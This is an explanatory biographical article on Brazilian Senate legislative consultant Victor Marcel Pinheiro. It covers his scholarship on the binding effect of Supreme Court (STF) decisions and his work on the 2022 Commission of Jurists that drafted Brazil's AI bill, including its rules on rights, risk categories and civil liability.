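# Victor Marcel Pinheiro: Brazilian Senate legislative consultant and law scholar

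## Who is Victor Marcel Pinheiro, and what does a Senate legislative consultant do?

Victor Marcel Pinheiro is a Brazilian scholar of public law and a legislative consultant at the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress. He wrote *Decisões Vinculantes do STF* (2021), a book on the binding force of decisions by the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF). In 2022 he sat on the Commission of Jurists, a group of 18 experts whose draft became the basis of PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill.

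He is easy to confuse with two other Brazilian legal writers, Victor Sales Pinheiro and Victor Aguiar Jardim de Amorim. A search for "Victor", "STF" and "AI" will also turn up Victor, software that the STF developed to sort appeals.

Pinheiro's name is on the cover of the book, and the Senate published the commission's membership. His regular work is much harder to trace because legislative consultants write in confidence for senators, who then sign the texts. Understanding his contribution to Brazilian legislation therefore requires knowing how that office works.

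### The Legislative Consultancy

The Legislative Consultancy, or Conleg, is the Senate's own body of career specialists. The Senate created it by resolution in 1960. At a session for its 65th anniversary, recorded in the Senado Federal's *158ª Sessão Especial* (2025), Senator Izalci Lucas said the original idea was that a parliament needed technical knowledge and a structure of its own to stand up to the executive. A minister who wants a new law can call on a whole ministry to write it. Without an office like Conleg, a senator would have to rely on personal staff, outside interests, or the same ministries that the Senate is supposed to oversee.

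Consultants are civil servants chosen by public competition. Danilo Aguiar, who ran the Consultancy from 2016 to 2025, told the anniversary session that the selection combines examinations with an assessment of qualifications. Many consultants stay for a long time. Aguiar came from Recife in 2004, aged 24, and had been a consultant for 21 years when he spoke. The Senado Federal treats legislative consultants as a separate category of employee in its staff regulation, which also has categories for lawyers, analysts, technicians and assistants.

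Each consultant belongs to a subject area. Undated slides from Aguiar's time as head of the Senado Federal's *Consultoria Legislativa* list 160 consultants in 22 areas. The figures may have changed since, as the Senate appointed a new group of consultants in October 2025. The consultants include lawyers, economists, engineers, doctors and political scientists. Dividing the work by subject is meant to put each request in front of someone who knows the topic, but many bills involve several areas. A bill on AI, for example, could raise questions of civil liability, public administration and data protection.

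Senate legislative consultants draft bills, amendments and committee opinions (*pareceres*), in which the senator in charge of a bill recommends that a committee approve, reject or change it. They also write speeches and prepare technical notes and studies for senators who need to understand a question before taking a position. They advise senators and their staff orally, and sit in on committee meetings and floor sessions. Aguiar's slides also cover Senate oversight, including evaluations of public policy, committees of inquiry, formal requests for information, and hearings at which senators question nominees for high office.

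Consultants often face very short deadlines. Bruno Dantas, who headed the Consultancy from 2007 to 2011 and later joined Brazil's federal audit court, recalled a night when the head called a few colleagues into his office. The Senate's justice committee had decided to vote on a bill that had been pending for five years, and it needed an opinion by the next morning. Paulo Henrique de Holanda Dantas, the head in 2025, said consultants got similar calls at home in the evening.

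### Impartiality, confidentiality and authorship

Aguiar's slides list impartiality, secrecy and attention to the requesting senator's political profile among the premises of the work. Impartiality seems at first to conflict with fitting a text to one politician's views.

The senator chooses the political aim, and the consultant works out whether the law allows it and how to word it. Aguiar told the anniversary session that a draft has meaning only when it expresses what a senator wants to do, since only senators hold a mandate from voters. The Senate's advocate-general, Gabrielle Tatith Pereira, added that the Consultancy serves every senator, whatever their party, ideology or agenda. Consultants can therefore hold opinions and write texts that take a side and still be impartial, as long as they give every senator the same quality of help.

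Consultants have room to object. Bruno Dantas praised senators for letting the Consultancy answer "yes", "no" or "depends", where "depends" means the idea could work if the senator agreed to change it to fit the Constitution. A consultant may therefore shape a bill a good deal. But these duties also allow the same consultant to draft a bill for one senator and, a month later, an opinion against it for another. A text is therefore weak evidence of what its drafter believes, even when an outsider knows who drafted it.

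Outsiders usually don't know who drafted a bill, because the exchange between senator and consultant is confidential and the finished bill carries only the senator's name. Roberta Assis, the Consultancy's general coordinator, described the job as being brilliant "always from backstage", in someone else's voice. Often there is also no single author. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, a former president of the Senate, said that several people frequently work on one text, and Paulo Dantas said that opinions and studies come out of discussion and revision among colleagues. The senator's office and the committee can then change the draft.

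Pacheco's own speech is the best illustration. He named three pieces of legislation he formally authored: the law on football companies, the vaccines law and the AI bill. He said the credit should not go to the senator alone, because a team writes the work and corrects its faults, and that senators owe this to the Consultancy. Compliments are expected in a birthday speech, but Pacheco had little reason to share credit for the AI bill he signed unless consultants had really worked on it. He did not say who wrote which part, and neither he nor anyone else at the session mentioned Pinheiro in connection with this legislation.

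Pinheiro works in the office that drafts the Senate's bills on constitutional law and AI, but neither his job there nor the absence of his name from a bill shows whether he worked on it. Consultants' drafts are not a matter of public record in the way that his seat on the Commission of Jurists is.

### How a bill becomes law, and what the STF does

The Brazilian Congress has two houses. The Senate has 81 members, three for each state and three for the Federal District. The Chamber of Deputies has 513, with seats divided roughly by population. A bill starts in the Senate if a senator introduces it, and in the Chamber if it comes from a deputy or the president of the Republic.

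In either house, the bill first goes to one or more committees. Each committee assigns it to a rapporteur, the member who studies the bill and presents an opinion on it. The rapporteur can propose amendments to particular articles. If the changes are large or several bills cover the same subject, the rapporteur can instead propose a complete new text, called a substitute bill (*substitutivo*). Committees make the final decision on some bills, while others go to a vote of the full house.

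The second house then reviews the bill. If it approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it makes changes, the bill returns to the first house, which can accept or reject them but cannot write a third version. The president has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority of deputies and of senators.

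AI legislation has already gone through much of this process. When the Commission of Jurists first met, on 30 March 2022, the Senate had three AI bills before it, including one from the Chamber. According to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the commission was to help draft a substitute for all three. Pacheco introduced the main result of its work as a new bill in 2023, and by November 2025 that bill had moved from the Senate to the Chamber.

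The STF can still strike down a law that has passed through all these stages. The president nominates the court's eleven justices, and the Senate confirms them after hearings that consultants help prepare. Like many supreme courts, the STF decides constitutional questions in appeals from ordinary lawsuits. It also carries out abstract review, in which it judges whether a law is constitutional without deciding a dispute between two parties. The Constitution limits who can request abstract review to a list that includes the president, state governors, the governing boards of both houses of Congress, the national bar association and any political party with a seat in Congress.

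Brazilian lawyers refer to the three main types of action for abstract review by their initials. An ADI is a request for the court to declare a law unconstitutional. An ADC is a request for it to declare a federal law constitutional, typically because lower courts have disagreed about it. An ADPF is a request for it to protect a fundamental principle of the Constitution in cases the other actions do not cover, such as a challenge to a law older than the 1988 Constitution.

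Decisions in these actions have binding effect (*efeito vinculante*), so other courts and the public administration must follow them. A binding súmula, a short statement of a settled point in the STF's constitutional case law, has the same effect. Binding effect does not extend to Congress when it legislates, so Congress may pass another law on a subject where the court has struck one down, though the court may strike down the new law too. Part of a legislative consultant's job is to warn senators when a proposal conflicts with the Constitution, which in practice means predicting how the STF would rule on it.

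One difficulty with such predictions is whether a decision binds only for the particular law the court examined or whether the court's reasons bind too. Pinheiro's academic work is largely about this question, and he argues that the reasons do bind.

### Education and career

The earliest firm date in Pinheiro's career is 2013, when he defended his master's dissertation in law, *As decisões vinculantes do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, at the University of São Paulo. Roger Stiefelmann Leal chaired the examining committee, and the other members were Roberto Freitas Filho and Elival da Silva Ramos. The university's catalogue spells the author's first name with an accent, as Víctor, which can matter when searching for the dissertation. According to the catalogue, the dissertation was published online in May 2024, after the book on the same subject had come out.

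Almedina published that book in January 2021. Between the two works, in 2015, Brazil had adopted a new Code of Civil Procedure, which moved the country further towards binding precedent, and the book has a section on the code. The book's opening pages list the members of a scientific council of the IDP, a law school and research institute in Brasília. Justice Gilmar Mendes of the STF presided over the council, and its members included Ramos and Laura Schertel Mendes, who became rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists a year later.

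By March 2022, Pinheiro was working for the Senate. At the commission's first meeting, he said he was taking part as a citizen, a public servant "of this House", a lawyer and an academic.

He had a doctorate by 2023, when he was listed as "Professor Doutor" among the examiners of Maia Neto's *Processo legislativo, questões de ordem e precedentes*, a master's dissertation at the IDP. The other examiners were Paulo Gustavo Gonet Branco and Leonardo Augusto de Andrade Barbosa, with Rafael Silveira e Silva as supervisor. Maia Neto studied how the Senate interprets and applies its own rules of procedure, including the part that precedents play. The subject suited Pinheiro well because he works at the Senate and had written a book on the legal problem involved.

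In 2025 he was one of 17 volunteer reviewers for the second issue (July to December) of *Plenário*, a law journal that the Chamber of Deputies founded that year to publish research on the legislature and lawmaking. The reviewers assessed articles anonymously, so the published list of their names does not show which articles he reviewed. The editors list his affiliation as the IDP.

The IDP appears in records from 2021, 2023 and 2025, so a lasting connection of some kind seems likely. But these records do not establish that Pinheiro teaches or does research there, because publishers print a council's members whether or not the author teaches at the institution, examiners often come from outside, and the journal does not specify what its reviewers do at the institutions beside their names. His first degree is also unconfirmed, as are the subject, university, year and supervisor of his doctorate,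 the date he joined the Senate and his subject area in the Consultancy.

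## What does Pinheiro argue about binding Supreme Court decisions and lawmaking?

Pinheiro argues that when the STF decides whether a law is constitutional, other courts must follow the legal rule behind the decision as well as the ruling on that particular law. He defended this view in his 2013 dissertation and returned to it in the 2021 book. The STF has mostly rejected it since 2010.

The dispute arises because any Brazilian judge can refuse to apply a law that the judge considers unconstitutional. With thousands of judges interpreting the Constitution, two people with identical claims can get opposite rulings. In a common law country such as the United States, lower courts must follow a higher court's earlier reasoning on the same point. Brazil inherited the continental European tradition, in which judges apply statutes and codes, and earlier judgments mostly serve as guidance. According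 to Pinheiro, Brazilians have debated for almost two centuries how to make constitutional interpretation uniform.

### From the 1875 decree to the 2015 code

Pinheiro starts his history under the Empire, when neither the highest court nor the Council of State managed to keep the law uniform. Portugal used a ruling called the *assento* to fix the meaning of a law for all courts. Decree 2,684 of 1875 brought the Portuguese *assentos* into Brazilian law and allowed the Empire's highest court to issue its own.

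The Republic used gentler methods to unify the law. The 1891 Constitution told state courts to consult federal case law when interpreting federal statutes, but lawyers read the clause narrowly, and the STF unified the law mainly by hearing appeals. A 1933 decree required state courts to interpret federal law as the STF did. In the 1960s the STF began publishing short statements of its prevailing case law, the original súmulas, which guided other courts without binding them. Constitutional Amendment 16/1965 then introduced a general form of abstract review.

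Abstract review decides whether a law is valid for everyone, whereas an appeal corrects only one judgment. Later reforms built on that advantage. Amendment 3/1993 created the ADC and made decisions in it binding, and two 1999 statutes extended binding effect to decisions in the ADI and the ADPF. Amendment 45/2004 added binding súmulas and general repercussion (*repercussão geral*), a filter that limits the STF to appeals on questions that matter beyond the parties. The 2015 Code of Civil Procedure listed the decisions that every judge must observe and required judges who depart from a precedent cited by a party to explain why it does not fit the case or no longer holds.

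These reforms made it fairly clear who has to obey the STF, but what exactly they have to obey is much less clear. Pinheiro's argument is mostly about the second question.

### One law in two states

Suppose State A passes a law requiring private car parks to give every driver the first half hour free. The STF strikes it down in an ADI because the law regulates private contracts, and only the federal Congress may legislate on civil law. State B has an identical law that nobody has challenged in the STF. A driver in State B sues a car park that charged for 20 minutes. Pinheiro sets out several readings of binding effect, and they lead the judge in State B to different conclusions.

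On the narrowest reading, binding effect only gives extra force to the operative part of the decision, the few lines that announce the result. Those lines concern only State A's law. The judge in State B may find the STF's reasoning persuasive, but is free to uphold the local law and order a refund. The car park would then have to appeal.

Under two other readings, binding effect changes the consequences of disobeying the STF. In one, it is a duty of office that a judge or official breaches by ignoring the STF. In the other, it gives the injured party a faster remedy, the *reclamação*, a complaint that goes straight to the STF. Both would matter a good deal to a car park in State A whose judge kept applying the invalidated law, but neither alone gives the judge in State B anything new to obey.

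A broader reading extends the ruling to other laws with similar content. State B's law would then be invalid along with State A's, because the texts match. If State B had instead capped the fees in private parking contracts, the constitutional defect might be exactly the same, but the judge would have to argue about whether the two texts were similar enough.

Pinheiro defends the transcendence of the determining reasons, under which the rule the STF used to resolve a question binds in later cases. On this view, the judge in State B must apply the rule that states may not regulate these contracts, whether the local law copies State A's or takes a different approach, unless the judge can show a relevant difference. Soares (2012), in *A transcendência dos motivos determinantes aplicadas às decisões do STF*, likewise says that similar laws of any state or municipality get the same treatment.

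Pinheiro bases this reading on equality and legal certainty. Drivers and car parks in the two states are subject to the same Constitution, so it would be odd if their rights depended on which state's law someone happened to challenge first. The owner of a car park in State B also needs to know today whether to charge for the first half hour, and cannot wait years for an appeal. Pinheiro describes binding precedents as decisions that resolve cases through universalisable rules, meaning rules that the court would have to accept in every case with the same relevant features.

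Another argument comes from the wording of the reforms. Abstract review already had effect *erga omnes* ("towards everyone"), so once the STF struck down State A's law, the law was void even for people who had taken no part in the case. Pinheiro distinguishes this from binding effect. If binding effect only repeated it, the 1993 amendment would have added very little. This is a decent argument against the narrowest reading, but it doesn't prove the broadest one, since a new duty of office or a new remedy would also have been an addition.

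### How to find the rule in a decision

To follow the STF's reasons, a judge must know which of them are binding. STF judgments can run to hundreds of pages, and much of the text is history, doctrine and replies to other justices. Lawyers in common law systems separate the *ratio decidendi*, the part that binds, from *obiter dicta*, or incidental remarks.

Pinheiro reviews the main views on this distinction. Sceptics doubt that a decision has a single *ratio*. On a result-centred model, later courts pay more attention to the outcome on the facts than to the rule the judges announced. Others look for the rule that was necessary to the result, and some would drop the distinction. Pinheiro himself defines the *ratio* as the legal rule *sufficient* to resolve a legal question.

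Whether the *ratio* is defined as what was "necessary" or "sufficient" for a decision affects which grounds bind in common cases. If the STF struck down the parking law on the independent grounds that states cannot legislate on civil law and that the law violates free enterprise, neither ground would be strictly necessary, because the law would fall on either one alone. A necessity test would therefore leave the decision with no *ratio*, while a sufficiency test would make both grounds binding. Marinoni, a leading Brazilian writer on civil procedure, also discusses judgments with two *rationes* and examines the *ratio* as a proposition both necessary and sufficient for the decision.

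Tying the *ratio* to a legal question rather than a whole case suits abstract review, where there may be few facts. One judgment can also settle several questions and so contain several *rationes*.

The way the STF deliberates creates a harder problem. Each of its eleven justices can write a separate opinion, and a majority may agree on the result without agreeing on why. If four justices strike down the parking law because of the division of powers, four because of free enterprise, and three dissent, the law falls by eight votes to three, but neither reason has a majority. The judge in State B then has a clear result but no rule that most of the court endorsed. Pinheiro devotes a section to the court's deliberative model and its volume of judgments. Silva (2014), in *Vinculação de decisões do STF*, goes much further, arguing that the court's procedures for deliberating and the way it structures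 and justifies decisions are obstacles to working with precedent. This seems the most serious practical problem for the theory, because a better definition of *ratio* doesn't help when no majority agreed on a reason.

### Overruling, narrowing and extending

Pinheiro argues that courts can overrule, narrow or extend binding precedents in some circumstances, so that the STF's first decision on a subject does not permanently fix how the constitution is interpreted.

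In the parking example, the STF could overrule its rule if it came to see free parking as consumer protection, on which states may legislate. A judge could narrow the rule in a case about car parks on state-owned land, because a state setting prices on its own property is not regulating private contracts. If a city copied the law, a judge could extend the rule, which covers only states, to municipalities by analogy.

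Ordinary judges would do most of this work, in regular lawsuits and appeals. Pinheiro treats the *reclamação* as a subsidiary tool and says that holding judges or officials personally liable should be exceptional. This is sensible, because if every alleged misreading of a *ratio* went straight to the STF, eleven justices would be supervising the whole judiciary. Maués (2016), in *O efeito vinculante na jurisprudência do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, studied the complaints numbered 11,000 to 13,000 and found that three subjects accounted for most of them, which suggests that a few unsettled questions can generate many complaints.

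### Objections

Critics say that binding reasons breach the separation of powers, because a court that lays down general rules for future cases is doing a legislature's job. One reply is that the STF would have to state its reasons anyway, that Congress itself wrote binding effect into the Constitution, and that Congress can still legislate again. But the difficulty of correcting the STF weakens this reply. If the court misreads the Constitution, an ordinary law cannot correct the error, and an amendment needs three-fifths of each house in two rounds of voting. A mistake also does more harm when the court's reasons apply more widely.

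The complaint about rigidity is that lower courts would stop contributing to constitutional interpretation and merely carry out orders. The operations just described give Pinheiro a direct answer, since someone has to decide whether a rule fits the next case, and that is usually a lower court. This answer holds only if the STF listens to lower courts, because the STF decides whether to take up a judge's argument for overruling, however good it is.

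Judicial independence raises a similar worry. Defenders of precedent usually reply that independence protects judges from pressure by governments, litigants and superiors, but does not allow them to ignore the law. A judge who must apply a statute despite disliking it is still independent. This reply is stronger if judges are personally liable only in exceptional cases, because a judge who gets a *ratio* wrong in good faith is then corrected on appeal rather than punished.

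It can also seem unfair for the case about State A's law to decide a dispute in State B, since nobody from State B took part in it. But the driver and the car park still get their own hearing, where they can argue that the rule does not fit their case or that the STF should abandon it, though they can no longer argue the question as if it were new.

The last objection is that precedent belongs to the common law and will not work in Brazil. Pinheiro's history weakens the simple form of this objection, because the 1875 decree came out of Portuguese practice and predates the Republic. But if Brazil has been creating devices for uniformity since 1875 and still needs new ones, perhaps the devices were not the problem. Silva's argument about institutions and culture supports this reading, and Braz Pereira and Guedes (2022), in *Aspectos da vinculação de precedentes no STF*, conclude that the existing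 tools are insufficient. Silva also says that Brazil adopted these tools mainly to reduce the courts' workload. Pinheiro bases his case on equality and certainty, and he discusses speed separately, as a doubtful justification.

### How the STF has treated the theory

The court first addressed binding effect in 1993, in a preliminary question in the first ADC. As Pinheiro reads that decision, binding effect extended the judgment to similar acts and made a *reclamação* possible. During the 2000s, the court went further and accepted the transcendence theory in several cases.

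The STF changed course in 2010, in Reclamação 3.014, a case much like the two-state example. Brazilian governments pay most court-ordered debts through a long queue but pay small ones quickly, and each government can set its own ceiling for a small debt. The STF had upheld the ceiling in a law of the state of Piauí. A lower court then refused to apply a similar law of Indaiatuba, a city in São Paulo state, and the city complained to the STF. The majority rejected the complaint because the earlier ruling concerned Piauí's law, and the court would not give binding force to the reasons behind that ruling.

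Later cases fit less neatly. Pinheiro discusses two of them under a heading that asks whether the court was returning to the theory.

ADI 4.029, decided in 2012, concerned provisional measures, which are decrees with the force of law that the president issues and Congress must then approve. The Constitution requires a joint committee of deputies and senators to examine each one first, but Congress had let a rapporteur give an opinion alone when the committee failed to act. The STF found this practice unconstitutional. Because hundreds of laws had passed that way, it upheld the challenged law, which had created a federal conservation agency, but it required Congress to follow the proper procedure from then on. Although the challengers lost, the court's reasoning changed how Congress handled every later provisional measure.

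In ADI 3.470, decided in 2017, a national trade union confederation of industrial workers challenged a Rio de Janeiro law against asbestos. The state law seemed to conflict with a federal law that allowed one type of asbestos, chrysotile. The STF upheld the state law because it found the federal permission itself unconstitutional. This finding was a step in the court's reasoning about the state law, but the court made it binding nationwide, which ended the permission throughout the country.

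A strict focus on the challenged law cannot explain what the STF did in either case. But the cases give Pinheiro less support than they first appear to, because the justices expressly announced the wider consequence in each. Under the transcendence theory, they would not have needed to, since the reasons would have bound automatically. A cautious reader could conclude that the STF's reasons bind only when the court says so.

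The court took a different approach in May 2017, when it struck down rules in the constitutions of Acre, Mato Grosso and Piauí that required the state assembly's permission before a governor could stand trial for a crime. It also adopted a thesis (*tese*), a one-sentence statement that no state may have such a rule. Theses serve some of the purposes that Pinheiro wants a decision's reasons to serve, and supporters like that they separate a legal question from the facts of one case. But a judge may apply a thesis without reading the argument that explains its limits.

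Araújo (2025), in *Transcendência dos motivos determinantes*, examined case law from 2010 to 2024 and found that the STF still generally rejects the theory when it decides *reclamações*. He argues that the 2015 code requires the opposite. So the judge in State B has a duty under the code to take the STF's reasoning seriously, but a car park that loses there usually cannot go straight to the STF by relying on the reasons in State A's case.

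### Consequences for lawmaking

If the STF's reasons bind the public administration too, State B's consumer agency should stop fining car parks, even though the state assembly has not repealed its law. The assembly may keep the law or pass another like it, but would struggle to get anyone to enforce it.

Even on the narrow reading, the court's reasons matter to people who draft legislation because they show what could be done instead. If State A's parking law was struck down only because civil law is a federal subject, a senator could propose the same rule for the whole country. If it was struck down because free parking violates free enterprise, the federal bill would probably fail too. The operative part of the judgment would be the same either way, so a consultant who read only that part could not advise the senator.

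Decisions such as ADI 4.029 also affect the procedure Congress follows to pass laws. Pinheiro has worked on that procedure in the Senate, where in 2023 he coordinated the Secretariat-General's technical-legislative advisory office, whose staff provide technical support for the legislative process.

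## How did Pinheiro come to work on Brazil's AI bills, and what did he contribute?

Pinheiro's public role in the AI bills began in February 2022, when Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed him to the Commission of Jurists. He spoke at its first meeting, moderated one of its hearings and helped write its draft. The commission presented the draft as the joint work of all 18 members, so its rules, including those on who pays when an AI system causes harm, cannot be attributed to him individually.

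### Three bills and a commission

Of the three AI bills before the Senate, two came from senators: PL 5051/2019 from Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 from Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The third, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies. Its author, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, told the commission at its first meeting that he had deliberately written a bill of principles rather than try to foresee everything AI might involve. He hoped the law would encourage patents, university research and economic growth.

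Some of the jurists doubted that principles would be enough. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of that meeting, Clara Iglesias Keller asked for concrete rights, including a way to contest the use of an AI system, and warned against self-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake. Filipe Medon did not want a law that only repeated principles from international documents.

Pacheco had created the commission on 17 February 2022. Its chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for federal law outside constitutional questions. Its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a specialist in data protection. In a message that Senator Eduardo Gomes read out at the first meeting, Pacheco said the members came from universities, legal practice and public service. Pinheiro belonged to all three groups, which may help explain why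 Pacheco chose him, although the message gave no reasons for individual appointments.

The work plan gave the commission 120 days to hold public hearings in April and May, hold an international seminar in June, and write its report by 12 August. Cueva and several members said at the outset that this was very little time, and in May Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, asked the commission for an extension. The commission heard more than 50 experts, received over a hundred written submissions, and approved its report on 1 December 2022.

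### Pinheiro's first statement

At the meeting on 30 March, each member had about three minutes to speak. Pinheiro used his to argue that AI regulation is a political matter as well as a technical one. He agreed with his fellow member Ana Frazão that regulating AI involves trade-offs. Experts cannot settle these with technical knowledge alone, even though the details are specialised and change every day. Pinheiro added that AI can influence how people choose the course of their lives.

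He then said that no country or international body had yet produced a settled model, in binding law or in softer guidelines, so Brazil would have to look to its own experience. He mentioned the 2014 law on internet rights (the Marco Civil da Internet), the 2018 data protection law (the LGPD), and the Constitution as interpreted by the STF, whose decisions he has written a book about.

His most distinctive point was that low public trust in the state made the task harder, because the law would cover the use of AI by government as well as by business. He said surveys show that Brazilians have comparatively little confidence in state institutions. He did not explain why this would make the task harder, but presumably people who distrust the state will not accept its word that an algorithm is fair, or that an official has checked a company's algorithm properly. He concluded that the commission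 should hear widely from civil society, public authorities and different sectors.

Pinheiro's statement concerns only how to approach the subject. Mariana Valente used her time to raise a possible ban on facial recognition in policing, and Medon argued against a single liability rule for every kind of AI. Pinheiro made no such proposal, so his statement gives little basis for guessing which rules he later favoured.

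It also differs in emphasis from the commission's later explanatory statement to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), which starts from the premise that there is no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating economic value. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the commission defined a trade-off as a choice in which one option excludes the other. A duty to test hiring software, for example, can protect applicants and cost the employer money without putting the employer out of business. Still, the explanatory statement is not a reliable guide to Pinheiro's own view.

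The commission did agree with him that Brazil should not simply copy foreign rules, but this was a common view in the group. The commission credited the warning to speakers at the June seminar, and Bruno Bioni and Keller had also stressed Brazilian conditions at the first meeting.

### The hearing of 29 April

Pinheiro's other substantial appearance was at a hearing on the economic and social effects of AI, which he and Valente moderated by video. The transcript is in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He opened by saying the panel would show various benefits and some risks of AI, and he named consumption, research, education, health services, freedom of expression and democracy as areas it affects.

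The speakers mostly came from organisations that make or use AI. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, for an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, said that a system's risk under the law should depend on its purpose. Using an example from the previous day's hearing, he said that a driverless vehicle planting seeds on a farm poses a very different risk from a driverless car on a public street. Samanta Oliveira, who worked at the online marketplace Mercado Livre and spoke for an association of digital businesses, also wanted the law to regulate uses rather than the technology. Mariane Schettert, from the service sector, asked for training and education because many people feared losing their jobs.

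Allan Rocha de Souza, a copyright scholar, discussed text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material that AI developers rely on to train their systems. He said Brazilian researchers who did this were on the edge of legality, and that in joint projects the analysis was often done by partners in countries such as Japan or Singapore, where the law allowed it. Rogéria Leoni Cruz, legal director of the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, said AI could make diagnosis more precise, but warned that algorithms' predictions about patients come with no explanation of how they were reached.

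When the speakers had finished, Pinheiro asked whether people can find out why an AI system produced a decision or suggestion that affects their interests. He pointed out that Brazil already had some experience with this question in consumer credit. The Cadastro Positivo law of 2011 regulates databases of payment histories, which companies use to calculate credit scores. He thought this law and later STJ decisions had brought some progress on profiling, which sorts people into categories by their consumption and behaviour. He asked Oliveira and Schettert what their sectors had learned from explaining scores and profiles.

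This was a good question because it concerned a Brazilian law that companies had been applying for a decade, rather than transparency in general. If a lender turns down a woman who has always paid her bills, it doesn't help her to hear that "an algorithm assessed your profile". But if she learns that her score fell because the database shows an unpaid phone contract, she can check the record and correct it. Pinheiro wanted to know how far businesses could go towards giving explanations that specific.

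He did not really get an answer. Oliveira, who had only a few minutes, said that banks and payment companies report information in a standard format to the credit databases, which use it to build their models. She saw an opportunity there for AI regulation. But even with standardized inputs, a borrower would still not know why her score is low. Schettert said that AI cannot explain the reasoning behind its answers and should therefore only support human decisions. Cruz came closest to answering, although Pinheiro had not directed the question to her. She proposed that the law guarantee some way to understand which information mattered to a result.

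The commission's draft gave people a right to an explanation of an AI system's decision, recommendation or prediction, and it classed credit assessment as high-risk. Pinheiro said that practically every speaker so far had raised transparency, and the commission devoted a whole panel to it on 12 May, moderated by Claudia Lima Marques and Keller. Neither rule should therefore be attributed to his question.

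The draft included several other requests from his panel in some form. It allowed research institutions, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to mine data without infringing copyright, under certain conditions. It provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision, and it tied liability to risk, as Camargo had asked. The hearing probably contributed to these choices, but the proposals came from the witnesses, and Pinheiro's role was to moderate.

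### Who wrote the draft?

On 18 May the commission divided the drafting among five subgroups, which covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. At the last meeting (Senado Federal, *10ª*, 2022), Mendes named Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente as the coordinators and said that they had produced several chapters of the draft.

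She then thanked seven other members, including Pinheiro, for taking a very active part in the discussions, the writing of the texts, and the comments and analysis. Thanks at a final meeting tend to be generous, but she credited particular people with particular work, so Pinheiro probably contributed to the drafting and did not lead a subgroup. Her remarks do not connect him to a specific chapter.

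Mendes separately thanked Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, one of the commission's 18 members, as a Senate consultant who had supported it throughout with technical notes. She listed Pinheiro with the jurists, which suggests that he was there mainly to give his own opinions rather than the confidential support that consultants normally give senators.

The members built their draft on rights, risk categories and internal controls. Anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, would have basic rights, including the right to know that they were dealing with AI and the right not to suffer discrimination. People could also contest decisions with legal or other significant effects. The draft banned a few uses as excessively risky, such as government scoring of citizens' general social behaviour. It classed others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis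 and the administration of justice. Businesses could use AI for these purposes if they documented and tested their systems and took steps to prevent discriminatory bias.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Medon and Doneda moderated the commission's panel on civil liability on 13 May. Pinheiro did not discuss civil liability in his statements on 30 March and 29 April, so the rules below are attributed to the commission and, after that, to the Senate.

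Under the draft, suppliers and operators of AI systems would have to compensate in full for harm they caused, however autonomous the system was. A supplier develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put on the market or use in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

The victim's burden of proof would depend on the system's risk. For high-risk or excessively risky systems, the commission chose strict liability, under which it does not matter how careful the company was. For all other systems, it chose presumed fault, under which the company is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. PL 2338/2023 contained the same rules when Pacheco introduced it.

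Camargo's two vehicles illustrate the difference. Suppose a delivery company's driverless van hits a pedestrian. Autonomous vehicles that put people at risk are on the high-risk list. The pedestrian must prove the injury and show that the van caused it, but does not need to show that anyone was careless. Proving that it tested the van thoroughly would not help the company. It could avoid paying by proving that the accident was entirely the fault of the pedestrian or a third party, or that an outside event beyond its control caused it.

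Suppose a driverless planter, working in an empty field, crosses the boundary and flattens a neighbour's fence. No people were in danger, so this is probably a lower-risk system. The neighbour still has to prove the damage and its cause. The farmer then has to prove there was no fault, perhaps by showing that the boundary was correctly mapped, the machine was well maintained and someone was supervising it. The farmer does not pay if that evidence is good enough, but has to pay if nobody can establish what went wrong.

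Under PL 21/2020, by contrast, a victim would have to prove that the developer or operator was at fault, unless another law provided otherwise. The pedestrian would need evidence that someone made a mistake in designing, testing or running the van, and the company would hold most of that evidence. The neighbour would have the same problem with the planter. Either victim would lose if nobody could establish what went wrong. However, like PL 2338/2023, PL 21/2020 left consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes most businesses strictly liable for defective products and services.

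The commission's approach is much better for victims, and it meets Medon's objection to a single rule for all AI. But so much depends on the risk category that the parties have an incentive to fight over it. If a farm worker had been standing in the field, the neighbour could argue that the planter was a high-risk system. Strict liability also doesn't help a victim prove causation, which may be the hardest part when a system is opaque. And under the draft, each supplier or operator would pay according to its share in the harm. This is fair to a small company that provided one component, as Camargo had urged, but working out the shares could take years because, as he also told the commission, one application may contain dozens of AI systems.

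### From the commission's draft to the Chamber

The commission sent its text to Pacheco in December 2022. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, the bill Pacheco (2023) put before the Senate, opens with the same wording as the commission's first article. The Senate then set up a temporary committee to examine it and the other AI bills. Like the jurists, the committee initially had up to 120 days and needed longer. According to the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), it was still working on the bill in June 2024, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

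On 10 December 2024, the Senate approved a revised text that dropped the automatic link between high risk and strict liability. Consumer cases stay under the Consumer Defence Code, and other cases fall under the Civil Code and any special legislation. To decide which liability regime applies, a judge must consider how autonomous the system was, how much risk it posed and what kind of businesses were involved. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

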